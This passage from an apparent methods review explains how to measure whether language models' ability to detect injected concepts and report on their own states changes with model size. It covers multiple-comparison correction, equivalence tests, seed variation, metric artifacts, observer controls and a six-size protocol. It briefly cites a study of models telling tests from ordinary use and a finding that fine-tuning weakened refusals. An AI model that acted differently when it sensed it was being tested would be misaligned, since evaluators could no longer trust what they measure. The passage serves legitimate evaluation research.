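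With hundreds of comparisons, Bonferroni misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. It sorts m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no greater than 0.05 × i/m, where i is its place in the list, and counts it and all those before it as significant. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of whether models can tell tests from ordinary use, compared all 666 pairs of 37 models and found 381 significant differences after this correction, but the confidence intervals of the best models overlapped too much to rank them. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters, while instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within families.

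A researcher who tries several measures, prompts or injection layers and reports the most interesting curve also needs to correct for the number of combinations tried, because with enough choices almost any model family will show a dip somewhere.

To claim that a curve is flat, a researcher must do more than fail to find a difference. An equivalence test starts with a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The researcher then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. (A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one at each end.)

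*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) measured how well the activations of Qwen2.5 models predict brain recordings from nine people. It described the 3B and 14B models as statistically equivalent after a test found no significant difference (p ≈ 0.98). But a p-value near 1 can come from a tiny difference or a very noisy measurement, so it doesn't establish equivalence. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.013 for the difference and a 90% interval of roughly ±0.025, which would support equivalence for a margin of 0.03 but not for one of 0.01. For comparison, the 1.5B model scored 0.07 below the 3B.

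In the invented ladder, the 90% interval for an unpaired difference extends 7 points either way, so even two models with identical scores could not pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. To pass it 80% of the time when the models are truly equal, each would have to answer about 1,600 questions. Ferrara's tight bound on two models' advantage over guessing came from a test of this kind. Equivalence tests on three sizes can show that those models differ by less than the margin, but they can't show that a fourth size would stay within it.

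### Variation between training runs

Training the same model again with the same data and settings but a different random seed produces a different model, because the seed fixes the initial parameters and often the order of the training text. This variation matters for any claim about size, though not for choosing between two released models. If it had a standard deviation of 3 points in the invented ladder, each 2-point step would have a 32% chance of appearing reversed, even with an unlimited number of questions.

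*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurements across sizes. It added nine training runs to the existing one at each of five sizes of the Pythia family, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On most tasks that the models could do at all, larger models consistently scored higher and the random seed made little difference. On the harder tasks, models of every size stayed at chance.

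Two of the 50 runs were exceptions, both at the largest size, 410 million parameters. Their training became unstable, and their accuracy fell more than two standard deviations below the average for that size. A researcher who had picked one run per size would have had a one-in-five chance of including one of them, and could have mistaken its low accuracy for an effect of scale.

Even when average accuracy was stable, answers to individual questions differed between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of models that differed only in their seed, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found that κ settled at about 0.5. Two runs can therefore have the same accuracy while getting different questions right, and a self-report has to match the answers of the particular model that gives it. Measures of gender bias also varied widely between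 seeds, which they attribute mainly to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences in bias.

Results can vary between training seeds in larger models too. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters with eight seeds and found large differences in benchmark accuracy, even when the order of the data was fixed. Averages over many tasks can be much steadier. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3B model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. A single self-report test is more like one benchmark than an average of many.

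Fine-tuning adds its own variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and tested each model on 1,000 questions. The sampling error was ±3.4 points, and the variation between runs was roughly twice as large. Studies that train models to report on themselves should therefore repeat the training at every model size.

A standard deviation can be misleading if runs fall into separate groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks on adding and counting, with 200 to 250 seeds per size, then tested them on longer sequences than those in training. At many sizes the runs split into two clusters, one that had learned the general rule and one that had not. As size increased, the chance of a run landing in the successful cluster changed gradually, but results from only one run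 per size could jump from one cluster to the other.

A dip in the share of successful runs can also produce a U-shaped curve. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider. Among the successful runs, those with at least 50% accuracy, the average rose throughout, and only the share of successful runs dipped. Suppose, for example, that failed runs score 10 and successful ones score 80, 85 and 90 at three sizes. If 90%, 60% and 95% of the runs succeed, the overall averages are 73, 55 and 86.

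Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in larger models. Training many language models from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5 models 80 times with different seeds. They then trained each copy on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with the questions making up 10%. One group of the 0.5B copies never learned the answer format and scored near zero, while the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. All the 1.5B copies scored around that level or higher. In a separate experiment on English grammar, most networks with three layers scored around 70%. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Comparing one run at each depth could therefore show a gain of about 30 points or a drop of about 70.

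These experiments involve small networks or partly reset models, and none measures self-report. But a habit such as denying any inner states could plausibly develop in some post-training runs and not others. If it did, ups and downs in accuracy across released models would reflect which runs their developers happened to keep.

### Choosing a test that can show a trend

Researchers can rarely retrain a large model ten times. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of noise that takes less compute: the variation among the last few checkpoints (saved versions) of a single training run. Over the final 30 checkpoints of a 1B model, accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged over 1.7 points. Benchmarks that varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between seeds (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86). However, late checkpoints of one run can't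 show whether runs fall into separate clusters, since a run that failed early may be stable at the end.

Heineman and colleagues divide the spread of scores among different models by this noise:

signal-to-noise ratio = [(highest − lowest score) / mean score] / [standard deviation over checkpoints / mean score].

A benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio helps predict how often small models rank training datasets in the same order as 1B models do. The ratio explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks (R² = 0.626), while signal alone and noise alone predicted it poorly. Adding questions did not always raise the ratio, which was higher for a selection of 16 MMLU subjects than for the full set of 57.

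A researcher could choose a self-report test in the same way, but should use models outside the ladder to do it. Otherwise, choosing the questions that best separate the sizes would help create the trend the experiment is supposed to test.

The scoring rule also affects the signal-to-noise ratio. Heineman and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, measured in bits per byte of text. The ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a programming test.

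### Jumps created by the score

The effect of scoring rules on curves became a major dispute after Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, described abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these sudden improvements came from the metric. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets all L digits right with probability

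p^L.

Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily across five sizes, from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If errors on different digits are independent, the share of five-digit answers that are fully correct is 3%, 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. Accuracy per digit improves by the same amount at each step, but the score rises slowly at first and then steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability.

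Small tests can make a weak ability look absent. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will score zero on 50 trials about 60% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, even the smallest GPT-3 models scored above chance.

Concept injection has a similar scoring rule, because a reply must meet several conditions at once. If the chance of meeting each condition rose gradually with model size, the share of replies meeting all of them could still jump.

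Such a rule can create a jump but not a dip, since p^L always rises when p does. A false dip can appear only if the score can get worse as the underlying ability improves. Expected calibration error (ECE) can do this when stated confidence is fixed.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that sudden gains on MMLU and on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, persisted when continuous measures replaced accuracy. Zhao and colleagues' clusters also remained when the team measured the loss, a continuous score based on token probabilities.

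A continuous score may also measure something other than the self-report itself, which is why AUROC and d′ gave differently shaped curves for Park and colleagues' Qwen2.5 models.

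## Designs that make model sizes comparable

Asking more questions makes a curve more precise, but only changing the design can correct an experiment that gives one model size a stronger injection or a different kind of training than another. Most of these changes require more money or data, or narrow the conclusion.

### Choosing the ladder

Models compared across sizes should share a generation, pretraining data, a post-training recipe and numerical precision. The comparison should include coding variants or compressed copies at every size or at none. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* used an 8-bit version of the model, so a fair comparison with smaller Llama models would need 8-bit versions of those too, and would support conclusions only about compressed models.

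In practice, a study needs at least five or six model sizes to support a claim about how accuracy changes with size, because if it tests only three equally accurate models, their scores will rise with size by chance one time in six.

Testing base and post-trained versions at every size helps locate the source of a dip in accuracy. If only the post-trained models show the dip, post-training is the likely cause. OLMo 2 suits this comparison well. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists its base, imitation-trained, preference-trained and final checkpoints at 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B. But four sizes are few, and the 1B model has an extra reinforcement learning checkpoint, so its last training stage may have differed from that of the larger models. Base models also need a test that doesn't require following instructions, such as one that shows them a few solved examples and then measures token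 probabilities.

Repeated training runs are harder to find. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) separates models that differ only in their random seed from reruns with small recipe changes and from looser pairs such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Only the first kind isolates the variation due to chance in training. *DataDecide* (2025) provides three seeds at sizes up to 1B for 25 training corpora, and Van der Wal and colleagues provide ten seeds at sizes up to 410M. Cost limits such runs. *Pythia* (2023) trained one model per size because 25 seeds would have required about $10 million of computing. Repeated runs are therefore available mainly for models too small to answer questions about themselves reliably, although researchers can still use these models to study the calibration of token probabilities.

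A curve can also be steep because a family's small models are weak. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) trained models at four sizes under one protocol and released all the checkpoints as a reference. Comparison with these checkpoints showed that some model families improved steeply with scale only for this reason. A researcher who finds a steep self-report curve should check whether the smallest model is weak for its size.

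### Equal disturbance and equal difficulty

In tests that alter activations, the same injection strength can be barely noticeable to one model and overwhelming to another. *Steering Awareness* (2025) gives a formula for how detectable an added vector v is to an ideal linear detector:

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v),

where α is the injection strength and Σ describes how the activations vary from one ordinary prompt to another. If they vary independently along v's direction with standard deviation s, this reduces to α‖v‖/s. An injection of length 2 then has an SNR of 0.5 where s is 4, and of 4 where s is 0.5. Scaling the injection to the length of the model's activations therefore doesn't make it equally detectable at every size.

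The formula assumes normally distributed activations, so measuring the effect directly is safer. A researcher can tune α for each model until the injection shifts next-token probabilities on neutral text by the same amount in every model. Tuning on the detection score would remove the difference under study. Even models of similar size may need very different values of α. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a strength of 2.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 10 for Qwen2.5-72B, which both have 80 layers.

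Researchers should choose the layer and strength using concepts separate from those in the test, and try the same number of settings for each model size. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel searched 60 combinations of layer and strength for Qwen2.5-72B, 50 for Llama 3.1 70B, 40 for Llama 3.1 8B and 28 for Gemma 3 27B. Searching more combinations gives a model more chances to score well by luck. The researchers reduced this advantage by rerunning the best settings with 250 samples per concept.

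Every size should also answer the same items. If that is impossible, for example because small models can't do the hard ones, a statistical model can put the results on a common scale:

log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = a_i − b_j,

where p_ij is the chance that model i succeeds on item j, a_i is the model's ability and b_j the item's difficulty. On this scale a rise from 90% to 95% (0.75) is larger than one from 50% to 60% (0.41), so the top of the curve looks less flat. The price is an assumption that items have the same order of difficulty for every size, which the reversals on some ordinary benchmarks call into question.

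### Ability and response style

Forced-choice questions keep a model's tendency to say "yes" from affecting the results, and trials without an injection show whether it has that tendency. Researchers who still want a yes-or-no question often add factual questions as a control, to see whether an injection makes the model say "yes" to those more often too, though this control is also imperfect.

In *Introspection or entropy?*, Sridharan injected 50 concepts into 14 open models, at the same seven relative depths in each. The score was the shift toward "YES" on the detection question minus the shift on factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?", measured in logits. The average score was 0.013 (95% interval −0.138 to 0.163), so there was no overall sign of detection. But Qwen 1.7B scored +4.14 and Qwen 32B scored −2.83, and models from other families also scored far from zero, some above and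 some below.

Sridharan's explanation is that an injection pulls every logit difference toward zero, whatever the question. Suppose an injection halves them all. If a small model starts at −8 on the detection question and −4 on the factual ones, these rise by 4 and 2, and its score is the difference, +2. A larger model that starts at −4 and −8 scores −2. Detection would appear to fall with size, though neither model has detected anything. Reversed questions, such as whether the Earth is round, gave mixed results across individual models, but large logit differences in either direction tended to shrink.

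The remedy is to pick factual control questions that start from about the same logit difference as the detection question. The researcher has to pick them separately for each model size, so the control questions will differ between models.

Sridharan also asked models about one concept while injecting either that concept or a very different one. No model's rate of "yes" answers was significantly higher when the concepts matched. This control takes little extra work and shows whether a curve that rises with model size reflects identification of what changed or only a reaction to the disturbance.

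Written replies need more categories than success and failure. Lederman and Mahowald sorted them into coherent, denying introspection, garbled, off topic and hallucinated, and calculated detection rates over only the coherent replies and the denials. A denial counts because it is an answer, while a garbled reply isn't evidence either way. But if small models garble more replies, the remaining trials differ between model sizes, so a study should also report the rates over all trials. Graded answers, such as the probability of "yes", avoid much of this sorting and can reveal a shift too small to change the written answer.

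A null result at one size also needs a positive control, such as the copy of a model that Ferrara trained to report the changes. But according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, other researchers found that fine-tuning for detection had the side effect of weakening refusals.

### What an outside observer could work out

A model can sometimes report correctly on itself without access to its own states, as when Gemini judges its sampling temperature. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) reports a test in which models judged the temperature used to generate their own text and other models' text. They were no more accurate on their own text, and neither score beat the random baseline. The models seemed to rely on a general idea of what high-temperature text looks like.

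The observer should be as capable as the model and have the same training examples. If the same strong observer predicts models of every size, the margin between model and observer can shrink because large models are easier to predict. For example, if self-prediction accuracy is 50%, 60% and 70% as size increases, and the observer's accuracy is 45%, 58% and 70%, self-prediction improves while the margin falls from 5 points to zero. Matching the observer to each model's size avoids unfairly comparing small models with a much stronger observer, but requires an extra model at each size. For models trained to explain their activations, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) proposes training a different model to predict the same responses, which requires another training run.

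Singh and colleagues applied an observer control to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B read sentences, some of which described moral violations, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". A linear classifier found the direction in the model's activations that separated violations from harmless acts. The experimenters then sorted the sentences into two groups by their activations along that direction. After seeing labelled examples, the model predicted the group of a new sentence with accuracy well above chance. It could have done this by monitoring its own activations or simply by judging whether the sentence described something wrong.

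Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels of the 900 sentences before training the classifier. The resulting direction still existed in the activations, but it no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. They gave the 8B and 70B Llama models up to 499 labelled examples and repeated this 100 times for the 8B model and 50 times for the 70B. Accuracy fell close to the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the more common label.

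This undermines the original evidence, but it doesn't show that the models lack access to their activations. Even with full access, an arbitrary direction among thousands of dimensions is hard to learn from a few hundred examples. A linear classifier trained on the activations for the same examples would show how hard this is. The difficulty may also grow with model size, since larger models have longer activation vectors.

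In a version without moral labels, the groups came from the direction in which activations varied most. A classifier given only the input embeddings (the numbers that represent the words before any layer processes them) predicted the groups about as well as the models did.

The third case comes from Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. A model that knows the capital of France reads a claim that it is Rome. The experimenters measure how strongly the true and the false answer show up across its layers, sort each strength into three levels, and ask the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the embeddings of just two names. On test sets with equal numbers at each level, accuracy was:

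| Predictor | Llama 3 70B: true, false answer | Gemma 3 27B: true, false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33%, 33% | 33%, 33% |
| The model itself | 47%, 39% | 45%, 41% |
| Classifier given "France" and "Rome" | 49%, 51% | 53%, 50% |
| Classifier given "Paris" and "Rome" | 50%, 54% | 52%, 48% |

The classifier matched or beat the models without any sign that two answers were in conflict. But it learned from 450 examples and the models from 30, so the results in the table can't be used to rank them. They do show that a classifier can predict the labels at least this well from the text alone.

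Singh and colleagues state the general requirement that the label have low mutual information with the text and high mutual information with the activations. Taken literally, this is impossible for any fixed model, because the text determines the activations, which determine the label. The requirement makes sense only for an observer who doesn't know the model's parameters or can't run it. Injection experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter's random choice determines the label, and the text contains no information about that choice.

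### Changing the text as well as the activations

An injection test can still fail to distinguish access to activations from a general sense that something is odd. When Singh and colleagues allowed only two answers, injection or nothing, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B also reported an injection after a prompt that merely described the model as obsessed with a concept.

The researchers then added a third answer option, that someone had manipulated the prompt, and told the models that each kind of trial made up a third of the total. Llama 70B scored near chance and mostly answered "injection". Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Qwen2.5-72B reported either kind of change in at most 7.7% of altered trials. With two options, Llama 3.1 8B had detected some injections, though less clearly than the 70B model. With three, it did no better than guessing on both kinds of altered trial.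 A second wording changed Llama 70B's answers but didn't improve them. It now labeled real injections as injections and as prompt manipulations about equally often.

The failure is hard to interpret. The obsessive prompt is visible, so a careful reader with no access to activations could score 67% by identifying all of those trials and guessing between the other two kinds. A model that scores near 33% is failing at reading or at following the instructions, and its score is little evidence of whether it can access its activations. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that some prompts probably produce much the same activations as an injection, in which case no model could always tell them apart.

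They also argue that even success would not establish introspection in the strong sense. A model that labels the sentiment of a review also uses its activations, and nobody calls that introspection. They say strong introspection requires a second process that is about the first, and evidence from inside the network that one can change without the other. Researchers can measure how detection changes with model size without settling that dispute, as long as they claim only detection.

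Crossing the two manipulations keeps a model from inferring the change in activations by reading the text carefully. The experimenter decides at random whether or where to alter the activations, and separately whether or where to alter the text.

### A protocol for six sizes

The researcher tests whether larger models are better at locating a change in their activations. The first series is Qwen2.5-Instruct at 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B, all at 16-bit precision, and the second is the six corresponding base models. Before collecting data, the researcher publishes the hypothesis that accuracy rises with size, the rules below, and 5 percentage points as the smallest difference that matters.

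**Trials.** The model reads four short sentences. The experimenter injects a concept during one of them and, in a separate random draw, puts an out-of-place word in one of the four. The model knows that both can happen and must name the sentence with the altered activations. Someone who sees only the text will score 25% on average. A model that notices both changes perfectly but can't tell them apart will score

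1/4 + (3/4 × 1/2) = 62.5%,

because the two changes fall in the same sentence a quarter of the time. A higher score requires telling them apart.

**Items.** Each of 800 concepts appears once in each of the four positions, giving 3,200 trials per model. Lederman and Mahowald used 821 concepts, so 800 is feasible. If trials with the same concept correlate at 0.3, the standard error of a model's accuracy is at most 1.2 points. The same limit applies to the difference in accuracy between two model sizes if their scores correlate at 0.5.

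The researcher tunes the injections on 50 other concepts. This involves trying the same six relative depths in every model, setting the strength by how much it changes next-token probabilities, and fixing the best depth. The out-of-place words should change those probabilities by a similar amount. If an injection lowers any model's accuracy on simple questions about the sentences by more than 2 points, the researcher weakens the injections in all six models.

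In one set of control trials, a sentence is in capitals and the model has to identify it. A model that fails more than 10% of these trials can't handle the format, so the researcher reports it as untestable instead of giving it a low score. Separate yes-or-no control trials, half of them unaltered, measure hits, false alarms and refusals. They are accompanied by factual questions matched to each model's starting logit difference. The yes-or-no results are secondary and can't change the verdict.

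**Analysis.** The primary measure is accuracy on the four-way choice. The researcher bootstraps over concepts to estimate the difference between every pair of sizes, then uses a 95% interval widened to cover all 15 pairs at once (here about ±3.5 points) to identify reliable rises and falls, and an ordinary 90% interval (about ±2 points) to rule out differences of 5 points or more.

- The curve is rising if the largest model beats the smallest by at least 5 points, that rise is reliable, and the 90% intervals rule out a fall of 5 points between any two sizes. The mirror image counts as falling.
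- It is flat if all 15 of the 90% intervals lie within 5 points of zero.
- It is non-monotonic if it contains at least one reliable rise and at least one reliable fall.
- Anything else is unresolved.

These invented results show how the rules work:

| Accuracy from 0.5B to 32B (%) | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 38, 47, 45, 52, 58 | Rising | The only fall is 2 points, and its interval ends at −4 |
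| 40, 41, 40, 39, 41, 41 | Flat | No two sizes differ by more than 2 points |
| 30, 41, 52, 44, 53, 60 | Non-monotonic | The 8-point fall at the fourth size is reliable |
| 40, 44, 41, 43, 42, 44 | Unresolved | The spread is too wide for flat, but no fall is reliable |

If the six models are equally accurate, the researcher will correctly conclude that accuracy is flat across model sizes about 86% of the time. That rate will be much lower if the models' scores on the same concepts are uncorrelated, and the researcher will then need more concepts.

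Researchers should accept a non-monotonic result only if it appears again in a second run with new concepts and new wording. Even then, the result describes only the six models tested. To find out whether size is responsible, researchers can take the base model at which accuracy changes direction, along with the next smaller and next larger ones, and post-train each with the same open recipe and three seeds. These nine training runs would probably cost far more than the rest of the study, so they are worth doing only after the change in direction has appeared twice.
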